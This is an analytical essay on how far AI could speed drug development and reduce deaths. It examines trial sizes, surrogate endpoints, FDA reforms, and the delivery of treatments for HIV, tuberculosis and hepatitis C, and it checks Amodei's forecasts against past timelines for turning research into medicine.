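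Genetic support improved success rates most in Phases II and III, where AI has not yet shown an advantage. Only about 5% of the programmes now in trials have genetic support. If the industry's average success rate is 6.7% and programmes with genetic support succeed 2.6 times as often as those without it, their success rate is about 16%, compared with 6% for the rest. If AI also raised the Phase I pass rate from 47% to 75% and the two gains multiplied, about one in four candidates with genetic support would win approval.

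Genetic evidence already supported TYK2 as a target, because people who inherit a less active version of the gene are less likely to get psoriasis. Some of zasocitinib's success is therefore due to its having a good target.

The 2.6 figure may overstate how much companies would gain by relying on genetics. Researchers found most of the genetic evidence after the drug programmes had begun, and *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* warns that the benefit for new programmes is uncertain. However, King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that evidence from single-gene diseases predicted later successes. Finding a genetic link is also only an early step towards a drug. After 2020 researchers linked 645 more genes to type 2 diabetes, but only two are targets of drugs on the market.

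AI would be well suited to sorting through those links. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested only 1.1% of the gene-disease pairs that have genetic support. When companies started from such evidence, they took an average of 13 years to get from the genetic discovery to a first trial, and 21 years to get from the discovery to approval. AI could cut many of those 13 years even if trials took as long as they do now.

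### Drugs from an earlier generation of AI

Most of these drugs were made with old software. Nimbus chose its molecule in 2020, after years of work on TYK2, and the search for Mprosevir began the same year. Neither team had AI agents that could read thousands of papers or plan a series of experiments. Even Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, had not tested a drug in people by July 2026. If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March, the approval will be very little evidence of what the AI of 2027 can do.

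The record so far suggests that the problem stronger AI has to solve is choosing better targets. The older tools seem to have produced better molecules, but there is no good evidence yet that they chose better targets. A superintelligence might choose much better ones from existing genetic and medical data, at least where those data point to a single cause.

Trials of newer drugs will take years to show whether medicines made with AI succeed more often. If a team began a project today with the best available models and worked as fast as Mprosevir's developers, it would finish its trials in mid-2030. Drugs for diseases that progress more slowly, such as Alzheimer's, would take longer.

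## How short testing in humans could become

Medicines designed by stronger AI would still have to go through trials, so how soon they reach patients depends heavily on how short those trials can get. Amodei expects trials to take about a year for a drug that works very well. In his 2024 essay, he also argued that regulators should have approved the COVID-19 vaccines, his main example, in about two months instead of nine.

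Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials faster and cheaper, thinks Amodei is confusing a trial's success rate with its speed. A better drug is more likely to pass, but that doesn't make it quicker to recruit 1,000 patients at ten hospitals, ship refrigerated vials, or see whether side effects develop. She attributes the one-year figure to an interview with Amodei. In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, the host supposes that trials take a year, and Amodei says only that they will go much faster, "but not infinitely fast". His essay gives the same figure, though, so her criticism still applies.

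Her distinction is correct, but it leaves out effect size, which Amodei's argument depends on. A company that is nearly certain a drug works may still need thousands of patients to prove it if the benefit is small.

### What a large benefit saves

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo on a measure such as blood pressure. Researchers usually want a 90% chance of detecting a real benefit, and accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none. The number of patients they need in each group is

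n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² ≈ 21 / d²

Here d is the effect size, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 1.28 from the 90% chance.

Small trials often miss rare harms, though. If a drug harms a share p of patients, the chance that none of the n patients in a trial is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if 3,000 people take a drug and none has liver failure, researchers can be 95% confident that it causes liver failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 people.

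| Effect size | Patients per group | Harm rate ruled out if no treated patient is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 525 | Above 1 in 175 |
| 0.5 | 84 | Above 1 in 28 |
| 1.0 | 21 | Above 1 in 7 |

A trial only big enough to prove a very large benefit could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in ten. This is one reason companies run much bigger trials than the first formula requires. Fewer than 20 patients per group would have been enough to show that the psoriasis drug zasocitinib works better than a placebo, but Takeda enrolled hundreds in each trial.

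In the 1990s, regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan agreed on a guideline for drugs that people take for years to treat non-life-threatening diseases. Under the guideline, about 1,500 people should have taken the drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a year. A drug of this kind can therefore hardly get through testing in one year, even if it works perfectly.

### Osteoporosis, where good drugs aren't enough

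Osteoporosis is Teslo's main example. Thanks to a reliable rat model, 83.7% of Phase III trials for the disease succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases in the figures she uses. Yet each trial needs more than 10,000 people and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. She counts only two drugs left in late-stage development.

When a trial counts events such as fractures, its size depends on how many must occur in the two groups combined. For the same 90% chance of success, the number needed is about 42 / (ln r)², where r is the event rate on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. The trial needs about 840 events if the drug prevents 20% of them, 88 if it prevents half, and about 16 if it prevents 80%.

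If 2% of women on a placebo would break a hip within three years, a company needs about 5,900 women to test a drug that halves this rate. But effective drugs already exist, so doctors may refuse to give high-risk women a placebo. If the comparison group instead takes an older drug that cuts the rate to 1%, the company needs about 11,700 women to test a new drug that halves it again. Mary Bouxsein, a Harvard professor of orthopaedic surgery, pointed out in 2008 that partly effective treatments were making it harder to prove that better ones work.

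Long trials also deter investors, because a drug's patent keeps running while the company tests it. Teslo cites economists who estimated in 2015 that getting a treatment to market a year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. She expects AI companies to prefer diseases where trials give quick results, such as some cancers. If she is right, better drug design could speed up progress much more for some diseases than for others.

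Merck's osteoporosis drug odanacatib shows the value of these huge trials. *Proxy Praxis*, by the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, reports that the programme lasted 12 years and enrolled more than 16,000 women. The drug met its goals for effectiveness, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis found more strokes among the women who took it. Some older women have strokes without the drug, so a few cases wouldn't have proved that the drug was responsible. To detect a rise in strokes from, say, 1% to 1.5%, researchers need about 10,400 people per group. Making the drug better at preventing fractures doesn't reduce that number.

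### How the COVID-19 vaccines went so fast

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, and the FDA authorised the vaccine on 18 December. A superintelligence that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened those eleven months by two days.

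Testing of the Pfizer vaccine was about as quick. Its main trial began in late July and enrolled more than 43,000 people. By mid-November, 170 of them had developed COVID-19, of whom 162 had received the placebo and eight the vaccine.

| What helped in 2020 | Would it help again? |
|---|---|
| The vaccines prevented about 95% of cases | Yes, if AI can design treatments that work this well |
| Scientists knew which viral protein to target from work on related viruses | For well-understood diseases |
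| Infection was common, and people fell ill within two weeks | For common acute infections |
| Tens of thousands of people volunteered within months | Rarely outside an emergency |
| Governments paid for large trials and for doses made before the results were in | If someone accepts the risk of wasting the money |
| Regulators examined data as they arrived | Yes, for any disease |

The FDA also required less evidence than it does for full approval when it authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use in December 2020. It fully approved the vaccine in August 2021, 16 months after the first human trial began. Even the best case in Amodei's essay therefore took more than a year to meet the ordinary standard.

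His figure of two months would have required a different kind of trial. Pfizer gave its two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted to follow at least half the participants for two months after the second. Regulators could have skipped most of this wait only by accepting antibody levels as proof of protection, or by letting researchers infect volunteers on purpose. Doing so would probably have saved many lives, because the vaccines turned out to be very good. But nobody knew that in the spring of 2020, and a harmful vaccine given to hundreds of millions of healthy people would have been a disaster. Even the full trial, in which about 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine, could only rule out harms more common than about 1 in 7,000. Doctors did not recognise until 2021 that the vaccine can, in rare cases, cause heart inflammation, mostly in young men.

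### Measuring something sooner

A good surrogate endpoint can shorten follow-up. In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics set out to show that bone density could stand in for fractures. Doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s, and nearly every osteoporosis trial had recorded it, so the team needed no new experiments. It still took them 12 years to get the FDA's agreement.

They spent about five of those years collecting data on more than 150,000 people from 50 trials. Companies and research groups held the records separately, many datasets had changed owners in mergers, and each transfer needed a legal agreement. The team had about $2 million in total, some of it from the National Dairy Council, and did the work alongside their regular jobs. They found that changes in bone density accounted for more than 65% of the variation in how well treatments prevented fractures. They sent the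 FDA their first formal letter in 2018, and the agency took until December 2025 to decide.

A superintelligence could have done the statistics in minutes, but they were a small part of the delay. AI might also have tracked down the datasets and drafted the agreements, though the companies would still have had to sign them.

The Institute for Progress estimated that trials using bone density would need only 500 to 1,000 patients, take less than 18 months and cost less than $100 million. The trials will take longer than 18 months, because the endpoint that the FDA (2025) accepted is the change in hip bone density after 24 months. They are still a big improvement. Dennis Black, who helped lead the project, said in AuntMinnie's *FDA green-lights bone scan measurements in osteoporosis trials* that the old trials had made new drugs "just not feasible" for companies. But a trial of 1,000 women would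 almost certainly have missed odanacatib's effect on strokes.

A drug can also improve a surrogate without helping the patient. Fluoride made patients' bones denser but didn't prevent fractures, because it changed the bone's chemistry and made it brittle. The Institute for Progress calls fluoride exceptional, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent sudden death. When American researchers later compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo.

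Both failures give reason for caution about AI-designed medicine in particular. Researchers learn that a surrogate marker is reliable by studying existing drugs, and it may stop being reliable for a drug that works in a new way. Amodei expects AI to create entirely new forms of therapy, and old markers are least trustworthy for those.

### Simulating the control group

Some researchers hope to replace the placebo group with predictions of how the treated patients would have fared on placebo. If the predictions were perfect, a trial would need no control group and only half as many treated patients, because one of the two sources of random variation would disappear. For an effect size of 0.2, the trial would need about 263 patients instead of 1,050.

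The prediction has to be very accurate, though. If it is too pessimistic by 0.2 standard deviations, a useless drug will seem to have an effect size of 0.2. Patients on placebo often do better than expected. In the trial of Recursion's drug REC-994, for example, brain lesions shrank in 28% of placebo patients. Simulated controls are therefore safest where untreated patients nearly always get worse and the drug has a dramatic effect, but trials in those cases are already small.

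Researchers can also keep a small control group and supplement it with data from earlier patients. In January 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with prior information such as earlier trials or outside control groups. The FDA says these methods may be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, where there are few patients. Using earlier data can shorten recruitment, but researchers still have to follow the treated patients for just as long.

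### Starting trials sooner

Teslo wants the United States to copy Australia, where an ethics committee of doctors and scientists approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator. The regulator can still inspect a trial or stop it. People in the industry told her that Australian sites begin dosing patients about twice as fast as American ones.

The FDA's review is only a small part of the delay before a first human trial in the United States. According to *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department, the FDA has 30 days to object to such a trial, much as in Australia and China. But companies take an average of 380 days from requesting a first meeting with the FDA to submitting their application. Afterwards, ethics reviews and contracts with hospitals can take up to another 13 months. Australian trials can begin within 70 days of a final trial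 plan, and China requires companies to commit to starting within 12 weeks.

Some of the wait before an application comes from companies doing work nobody asked for, such as developing a full commercial manufacturing process for a drug they haven't yet tried in a person. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won't remove 'self-inflicted' delays*, Bilodeau (2026) doubts that the government's plan will stop this. AI could help a great deal here, since much of the work is reading requirements and preparing documents.

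Saving a year makes only a modest difference to a drug that spends ten years in trials, but it matters more when researchers learn from one early trial before designing the next. If each trial takes a year to start and a year to run, they can finish two in five years, or four if each starts within ten weeks. Teslo thinks AI needs data from these trials to improve, because good data on how drugs work in people can come only from testing them in people.

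### What regulators have changed

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a typical drug spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline. He blamed this partly on rules that assume most drugs don't work. He expects AI to overload the system with new candidates unless regulators prepare for them.

He asked them to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI methods, so they could adopt each one as soon as it worked. AI might predict how the body handles a drug, choose the dose, and replace toxicity tests in a second animal species. It might also simulate control groups and find surrogates, especially for ageing and brain diseases. These requests are sensible, but only better surrogates would do much to shorten long follow-up. He also wants more flexible accelerated approval for drugs that work "really well out of the blue", but doesn't explain how regulators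 would recognise such drugs before a trial.

The Petrie-Flom Center article proposes that regulators say which uncertainty each piece of required evidence resolves, and accept a substitute that resolves it too. Laboratory analysis can show that a near-copy of an existing biological drug matches the original, so another trial in patients may add little. But only a trial can show whether an Alzheimer's drug that acts on an untested target helps people.

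The FDA has made several changes since late 2025. Apart from accepting bone density, most are drafts or small tests.

| Date | Change | What it could save |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Accepts bone density in Phase III osteoporosis trials | One to three years of follow-up, and thousands of patients |
| January 2026 | Draft guidance on using earlier data | Patients |
| April 2026 | Two cancer trials begin sending results to the FDA in real time | Waiting between collecting data and deciding |
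| June 2026 | Clearer manufacturing requirements for Phase I, and a draft on when one main trial plus other evidence is enough | 6 to 12 months before Phase I; the cost of a second trial |
| September 2026 | Pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare first human trials | Time before Phase I |

Companies often run two Phase III trials at once, so dropping one saves more money than time. Real-time reporting addresses the delay that arises because hospitals now send data to the company, which analyses them before passing them to the FDA. But lawyers Tobolowsky and Valentine question what it will cost in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development* (2026). In the September pilot, the FDA will review parts of an application as companies finish them. The first applications will arrive in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited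 IND pilot* (2026).

The agency has also moved towards some of Amodei's requests. It has published drafts that would let companies use computer models to choose a first human dose and skip some animal studies. In October it announced a new framework for rare diseases. An analyst quoted in Jensen (2026), *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, thinks the framework may make approvals less of a "guessing game" for investors. Together these changes could plausibly take a year or two off the median of ten years. Getting down to one year would require much larger effects, nearly instant recruitment, and a disease where doctors can quickly tell whether the patient is better.

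### The shortest plausible times

The estimates below cover the time from the first human dose to a regulator's decision. They are rough, and they assume a very effective drug, willing volunteers and almost no administrative delay.

| Disease | What researchers have to wait for | Plausible minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Common acute infection | Illness or recovery, plus about two months of safety data | 6 to 9 months |
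| Fast-growing cancer | Tumours that shrink and stay small for months | 1 to 2 years |
| Alzheimer's disease, treatment | A difference in the rate of decline | 2 to 3 years |
| Alzheimer's disease, prevention | Symptoms in people at high risk | 6 to 8 years |
| Ageing | Deaths, or several diseases of old age | 5 to 10 years |

For infections, Amodei's one year is realistic, and preparation could shorten it further. The immunologist Lbachir BenMohamed and his team used AI to design a vaccine against the whole coronavirus family. In CIDRAP's *Artificial intelligence could usher in a new era of vaccine development*, he says the wait in another coronavirus pandemic could be much shorter. A company that had already tested such a vaccine for safety could skip months of work once an outbreak began. A vaccine against a rare infection would take longer to test, because few people in the trial would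 catch it.

Cancer trials can be quick because a scan shows within weeks whether a tumour is shrinking. Osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, went from its first patient in March 2013 to accelerated approval in November 2015. With a larger effect and faster recruitment, a drug might reach approval in half that time. But approval would come well before anyone knew whether the drug was a cure. The usual standard for a cure is five years, so a cancer cure first given to patients in 2029 would be confirmed in 2034 at the earliest.

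In Alzheimer's disease, a large effect would reduce the number of patients a trial needs more than it would reduce the trial's length. Lecanemab, which the FDA approved in 2023, slowed decline by 27% in an 18-month trial of nearly 1,800 people. A drug that stopped decline completely would have almost four times the effect, so its trial would need about a fourteenth as many patients. Its makers would still have to wait until the patients on placebo had clearly got worse, perhaps six months to a year, and then collect enough safety data.

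Testing prevention takes much longer, because people at risk can stay well for years. In one trial, 1,169 older people with early signs of the disease in their brains, but no symptoms, took a drug or a placebo for about four and a half years. The drug didn't work. In his essay, Amodei expects treatments to need "a few tries" in people. Two seven-year trials in a row would overrun the decade in his forecast, though three one-year trials would fit easily.

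How long a trial of an ageing drug must last depends on how much the drug reduces deaths and how soon. In a trial of 10,000 people in their seventies, about 3% of whom would normally die each year, a drug that immediately halved deaths would show a difference within five months. A drug that immediately cut deaths by 20% would take about three years to show one. Slowing ageing would probably reduce deaths only gradually, so the trial would take longer. American researchers have designed a trial of metformin, a diabetes drug, that would follow about 3,000 people for six years to see whether it delays several diseases of old age.

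Even that trial could not test Amodei's forecast of a 150-year lifespan, because a 70-year-old who enrolled in 2030 would not reach 150 until 2110. Researchers could look for a marker of ageing in stored blood from people who have since died, but they still would not know whether a new kind of drug that improves the marker also lengthens life.

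## From an approved treatment to fewer deaths

A new drug reduces deaths only if it reaches the people who would otherwise die. Amodei writes that medicines are cumbersome to develop, but "once developed they generally are successfully deployed and used", unlike nuclear power, which he says has been held back by regulation and misplaced fears. He is less sure that they will reach people in the poorest countries, where he guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits will arrive within five to ten years of powerful AI.

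### Smallpox and HIV

Smallpox is the best case for his view. It killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its vaccination campaign, and ten years later a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch the disease naturally. Smallpox suited such a campaign because one dose protected people for years, the freeze-dried vaccine withstood tropical heat, the rash made cases easy to find, and the virus infected only humans. Even so, people had the vaccine from 1796, about 170 years before they organised the effort that eradicated the disease.

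Amodei also mentions polio and Guinea worm, which each had fewer than 100 cases a year when he wrote. Guinea worm has no drug or vaccine, but health workers have nearly eliminated it, largely by teaching villagers to filter their drinking water.

HIV drugs are a better guide to what might happen with an expensive new medicine. Doctors in rich countries began using effective combinations in 1996, at more than $10,000 per patient a year. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year, and foreign donors later paid for treatment across Africa. *Global HIV statistics* (UNAIDS, 2026) reports that 32.1 million people were taking the drugs in 2025, up from 7.6 million in 2010, and that annual deaths had fallen to 570,000 from 2.1 million in 2004. About 85% of people with HIV in eastern and southern Africa now get treatment, similar to the 80% in North America and western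 and central Europe.

But treatment took nearly twenty years to reach about half of people with HIV. By UNAIDS's totals, 23% were on treatment in 2010 and 47% in 2015. Some of the delay was deliberate, because until 2015 WHO did not recommend treating people whose immune systems were still strong. Amodei's forecast of five to ten years also has to cover inventing and testing the treatments, so AI would have to spread them much faster than donors spread HIV drugs.

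### Tuberculosis and hepatitis C

Doctors have cured tuberculosis with combinations of antibiotics since the 1950s. Yet 10.6 million people fell ill with it in 2025 and 1.13 million died, more than from any other single infectious agent (Smith 2026, *WHO report*). Deaths have fallen by 35% since 2015, short of WHO's goal of 75%. Even so, WHO estimates that timely treatment has saved about 86 million lives since 2000 (Wang 2026, *世卫：2025年全球结核病发病和死亡人数继续下降*, a Chinese news report).

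Hepatitis C is a harder test for Amodei's claim, because its cure is recent and very effective. The tablets cure about 95% of patients and have few side effects. Regulators approved the first such treatments in late 2013 and early 2014. WHO's *Hepatitis C* (2026) estimates that 68 million people had the infection at some point between 2015 and 2024. Only 24 million of them were diagnosed, and 13 million got the drugs. About 239,000 people died of hepatitis C in 2024, just 12% fewer than in 2015.

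Doctors treated an average of 1.3 million people a year over that decade, while about 0.9 million a year caught the virus. At that pace it would take generations to cure the 47 million people who still have it.

| | Effective treatment since | Diagnosed | Successfully treated | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 1996 | 88% | 74% (virus suppressed) | 570,000 |
| Tuberculosis | 1950s | 79% | About 71% | 1.13 million |
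| Hepatitis C | 2013 | 36% | About 19% | 239,000 |

The treatment figures for tuberculosis and hepatitis C are rough, since each is the share of patients that doctors reach multiplied by the usual cure rate. Amodei is right that useful medicines usually get used, but a cure can count as "generally deployed" even if four out of five patients haven't received it after ten years.

### Why patients go without

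Many people don't know they are ill. Hepatitis C often causes no symptoms for decades, and doctors need two tests to confirm it. In tuberculosis, better diagnosis would save more people than a better drug. Health services recorded 8.4 million of the 10.6 million people who fell ill in 2025, and treatment succeeds in about 90% of ordinary cases, so about 7.6 million people would be treated successfully. A perfect drug for the same patients would add 0.8 million. Giving today's drugs to everyone who falls ill would add 2 million, or somewhat fewer because some of the unrecorded patients were already treated.

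Price used to be a huge obstacle to treating hepatitis C. The first of the new drugs cost $84,000 a course in the United States. A course now costs $55 to $100 in countries where generic companies have a licence to make it, and $300 to $500 in others, according to WHO (2026). Rich countries still pay more. Yet 11 million people have been diagnosed but not treated. Even at $500 each, the tablets for all of them would cost $5.5 billion.

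Patients have other costs. Tuberculosis drugs are usually free, but in national surveys an average of 47% of affected households spent or lost more than a fifth of their yearly income because of the disease, for example through travel and missed work.

Many health systems also lack money and staff. Countries and donors spent $6.6 billion on tuberculosis in 2025, 30% of the $22 billion a year that WHO wants by 2027 (Shetty, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*, 2026). The $15.4 billion shortfall is less than 3% of the $540 billion that Javorsky says private investors are putting into the race to superintelligence this year. International funding for HIV fell by 18% in 2025 (UNAIDS, *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms*, 2026).

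Good organisation can get a treatment to large numbers of people, even in a poor country. Egypt once had one of the world's highest rates of hepatitis C. Over seven months in 2018 and 2019, its government tested about 50 million people and offered free treatment to those who had the virus. WHO's *Efforts to eliminate hepatitis delivers gains but more action needed* (2026) names Egypt, Georgia, the United Kingdom and Rwanda, one of the world's poorest countries, as proof that countries can eliminate hepatitis as a public health problem.

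Some people avoid treatment out of fear or distrust. UNAIDS counts 66 countries that criminalise same-sex relations, and people who fear arrest avoid HIV clinics. Amodei worries that some people will refuse AI's benefits as others refuse vaccines, but he expects the problem to fade because most people eventually adopt useful technology. The return of measles is some reason to doubt this. The United States eliminated measles in 2000 but had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most in over 30 years, mostly among unvaccinated people.

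Even when prevention reaches people, deaths can take decades to fall. New hepatitis B infections have dropped by 32% since 2015, mostly because of vaccination, but deaths have risen by 17%, according to WHO's *Global Hepatitis Report 2026*. Most of the people now dying caught the virus as small children, about 30 years before it gave them cirrhosis or liver cancer. Vaccinating every newborn from 2030 would therefore prevent few deaths before 2060. Drugs could save many of those already infected, but fewer than 5% of them receive treatment.

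### Whether AI could also speed up delivery

AI already helps to find people with tuberculosis. Sands (2025), who runs the Global Fund, a large donor to tuberculosis programmes, says in *Global TB Report* that AI tools can detect the disease faster and more accurately. Since 2021, WHO has recommended software that reads chest X-rays. In a trial in Malawi reported that year, adults with a cough whose X-rays were read by software started tuberculosis treatment after a median of one day, compared with 11 days under usual care. Few of the 1,462 participants had the disease, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

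A good test can spread slowly, though. WHO endorsed a rapid genetic test for tuberculosis in 2010, and 15 years later only 59% of newly diagnosed patients had a rapid test as their initial test. Better software won't help much where clinics lack machines, electricity or staff.

Cheaper manufacturing would do little for drugs that already cost less than $100 a course. Patents are often the obstacle for newer drugs. Gilead's lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, prevents nearly all HIV infections. It costs more than $28,000 a year in the United States, but generic companies have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year in poorer countries from 2027. Brazil took part in the trials, yet UNAIDS says Gilead hasn't granted it a licence for cheap versions. In July 2026, a year after American approval, the donor-funded programme to supply the drug was reaching only a few thousand people, while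 UNAIDS thinks 20 million need this kind of protection.

Manufacturing matters much more for treatments such as the first CRISPR medicine, which cures the symptoms of sickle cell disease in most patients. The medicine costs $2.2 million in the United States, and patients need chemotherapy and weeks in hospital. About half a million babies a year are born with the disease, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, where few hospitals could provide this treatment. AI would help these children most by inventing a version that can be given as a simple injection.

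AI could probably improve delivery most by making treatments simpler. Simple treatments spread faster. For example, the share of patients treated for drug-resistant tuberculosis who were on a shorter, six-month course rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2025. Amodei gives the example of a malaria vaccine that people need only once, which would be far easier to deliver than drugs for every new infection. He also suggests releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease, so that health workers wouldn't have to reach each patient.

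Amodei also hopes AI will make poor countries richer, though he is less confident about this than about new medicines. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a mid-2026 survey, the median expert expected growth there to be close to 6% in 2050 even if AI progresses rapidly. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. African income per person would reach today's American level in 20 years if it grew by 20% a year, and in 62 years if it grew by 6%. Many forecasters in the survey blamed poverty and weak health systems for the remaining deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, and doubted that drugs discovered by AI would soon prevent many of them.

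### What curing cancer would add to life expectancy

Even if a cure reached everyone, it would raise life expectancy less than most people expect, because people saved from one disease later die of another. About one American in five dies of cancer, typically in their early seventies. Without cancer, people of that age could expect to live about 15 more years. A fifth of 15 is three, so curing all cancer would add about three years to American life expectancy, which is now 79.

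That is an average over everyone, but each person saved would gain about 15 years. A child saved at age two would gain more than 75 years, so a disease that killed only 4% of small children would lower life expectancy as much as cancer does now.

There is a simple way to estimate the effect of other cures. An adult's yearly risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If medicine prevented half of all deaths at every age, a 70-year-old would have the risk that a 62-year-old has today, and life expectancy would rise by about eight years. Preventing a share c of deaths at every age adds roughly this many years:

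8 × log₂(1 / (1 − c))

| Deaths prevented at every age | Years added |
|---|---|
| 20% (about the share due to cancer) | 2.6 |
| 47% (cancer, heart disease, Alzheimer's and suicide) | 7.3 |
| 75% | 16 |
| 95% | 35 |

The formula gives slightly less than three years for cancer because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in middle age than in old age. It also shows that cures add more years together than separately. Eliminating heart disease alone would add 2.9 years, but eliminating both heart disease and cancer would add 6.3, since people saved from one could no longer die of the other.

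If Amodei's promise in the investor video came true for everyone, American life expectancy would rise to about 86, roughly two years above Japan's today. To reach his figure of 150 this way, medicine would have to prevent 99.8% of deaths at every age, or 97% if, as some researchers think, the risk of death stops rising after about 105. A life expectancy of 95 in 2100, the experts' median forecast if AI progresses rapidly, would require preventing about three quarters of deaths.

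### Slowing ageing itself

A drug that slowed ageing would have a much larger effect, because the risk of death would take longer than eight years to double. If it doubled only every 16 years from the age of 30, life expectancy would be about 114. The drug would also delay cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, since all three become more common with age.

Old people would gain much less, because their risk of dying is already high and the drug would only slow its further rise. Someone who started the same drug at 60 would live about 11 years longer on average. To reach 150, people would have to start at 30 and take a drug that made the risk grow at less than a third of its present speed. Nobody has shown that any drug slows ageing in humans.

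Such a drug would also be harder to deliver than a cure for hepatitis C. Unless a single treatment were enough, billions of healthy adults would have to take it for decades. In rich countries, only about half of patients with chronic diseases take their medicines as prescribed, and healthy people have less reason to.

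## How past promises of medical breakthroughs turned out

People have often predicted the end of major diseases, and some of those predictions are old enough to check. The famous failures are a biased sample, because predictions that came true now look obvious and people forget that anyone doubted them. A fairer test is to pick a group of discoveries before knowing how they turned out, then find out what became of all of them.

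### What became of 101 promising discoveries

In *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched the 1979 to 1983 issues of six leading science journals. They found 101 articles that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. By October 2002, researchers had tested 27 of these ideas in published randomised trials, and 19 had positive results in at least one. Regulators had licensed five, and doctors used only one widely.

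With such a small sample, the true share that reaches a licence could be between about 2% and 11%. Other counts start from different points but give similar results. In *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024) estimate that 5% of animal-tested treatments win approval for use in people. *Animal to human translation* cites a study in which about a third of highly cited animal experiments led to randomised trials.

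Most of the 101 ideas were abandoned rather than delayed. If nobody had published a human study of an idea within 10 to 12 years, researchers were unlikely ever to test it in people. An AI that only sped up the work would have delivered the same five treatments sooner. To deliver more, it would have had to rescue some of the abandoned ideas or produce better ones.

It is unclear how many of the unused ideas were worth developing. Ideas reached human trials about eight times as fast when an author worked for a company. Companies may have picked the best ideas, or their money and experience may have made the difference. Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises* (2004), suspects that companies mostly develop research they were involved in from the start and seldom pick up what universities discover. If so, there were good ideas in the journals that nobody was using, and an AI that read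 every paper might have found them.

Ioannidis also offered a less hopeful explanation: many of the promises may have been wrong because biologists in the 1980s typically studied one or a few chains of reactions in the cell, whereas most common diseases involve dozens or hundreds of genes. He wasn't sure that the biology of 2004 would look any less naive in a decade or two, and he called it premature to believe a recent claim that all human diseases would be gone by 2050.

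### How long the successes took

In 2008 the same group traced the history of 32 well-known treatments. For each one, at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed that it worked. The median gap between the first description of a treatment and the highly cited study was 24 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 14 to 44 years, according to *The life cycle of translational research* (2008), a post on the medical blog Respectful Insolence that quotes the paper at length.

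Scientists did not spend all of those 24 years developing the treatments. Vitamin E, for example, had been around for decades before anyone claimed in the 1990s that it greatly improved survival. Later studies contradicted or weakened several such claims, and the median gap for those treatments was 44 years. The median was 17 years for treatments whose results held up or went unchallenged. The 17-year figure is a better guide to how long a useful treatment takes, but it covers only treatments that became famous, so it can't show how likely a new discovery is to lead to a useful treatment.

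Seventeen years is also the usual figure for how long research takes to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Slote Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three estimates of 17 years measured different things. One ran from original research to routine use, another traced advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of research papers, and the third ran from a drug's discovery to its sale. The first estimate was the sum of averages from separate studies. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for that range raises the total to as much as 23 years.

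Shortening the delay is valuable. Slote Morris and her co-authors cite an estimate that British research on heart disease brings health gains worth 9% a year if the delay is 17 years, and 13% if it is 10. But some delay protects patients. For 25 years, doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine to people with heart attacks as a precaution, without any evidence that it worked.

The longest estimate comes from a study of cancer, *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017), which dated each technology by counting the papers about it. Papers typically appear slowly at first, then multiply, then level off. The study puts the start of a technology where this growth speeds up most and its maturity where it slows down most. For monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made copies of a single antibody, the start is around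 1973 to 1975, when biologists learned to make them.

Cancer drugs approved between 1990 and 2006 arrived on average 41 years after their technology started and 9 years after it matured. Trials and the regulator's review took 7 of the 41 years. This supports the optimists, because the other 34 years were spent mostly on work that AI might speed up. If AI did that work ten times as fast, and trials and review took as long as before, the total would fall to about 10 years. If half of the 34 years was spent waiting for cells, animals and data, and AI could speed up only the other half, the total would still be about 26 years.

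McNamee and Ledley admit that a count of papers is a crude measure of knowledge, and they can't show that maturity causes success. Scientists may publish less about a subject once a drug for it is close to approval. Maturity also mattered much less for drugs that researchers found by testing substances on cells or animals to see what worked. Regulators approved 44 of 65 such drugs before the technology matured, but only 10 of the 73 that were biological products or aimed at a known target. AI companies mostly work on drugs in this second group.

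Drugs may also get through trials faster when the science behind them is mature. In earlier work on new drugs of all kinds, the same team found that drugs spent 11.3 years in clinical development if they entered trials before research on their target had matured, compared with 8.4 years if they entered afterwards.

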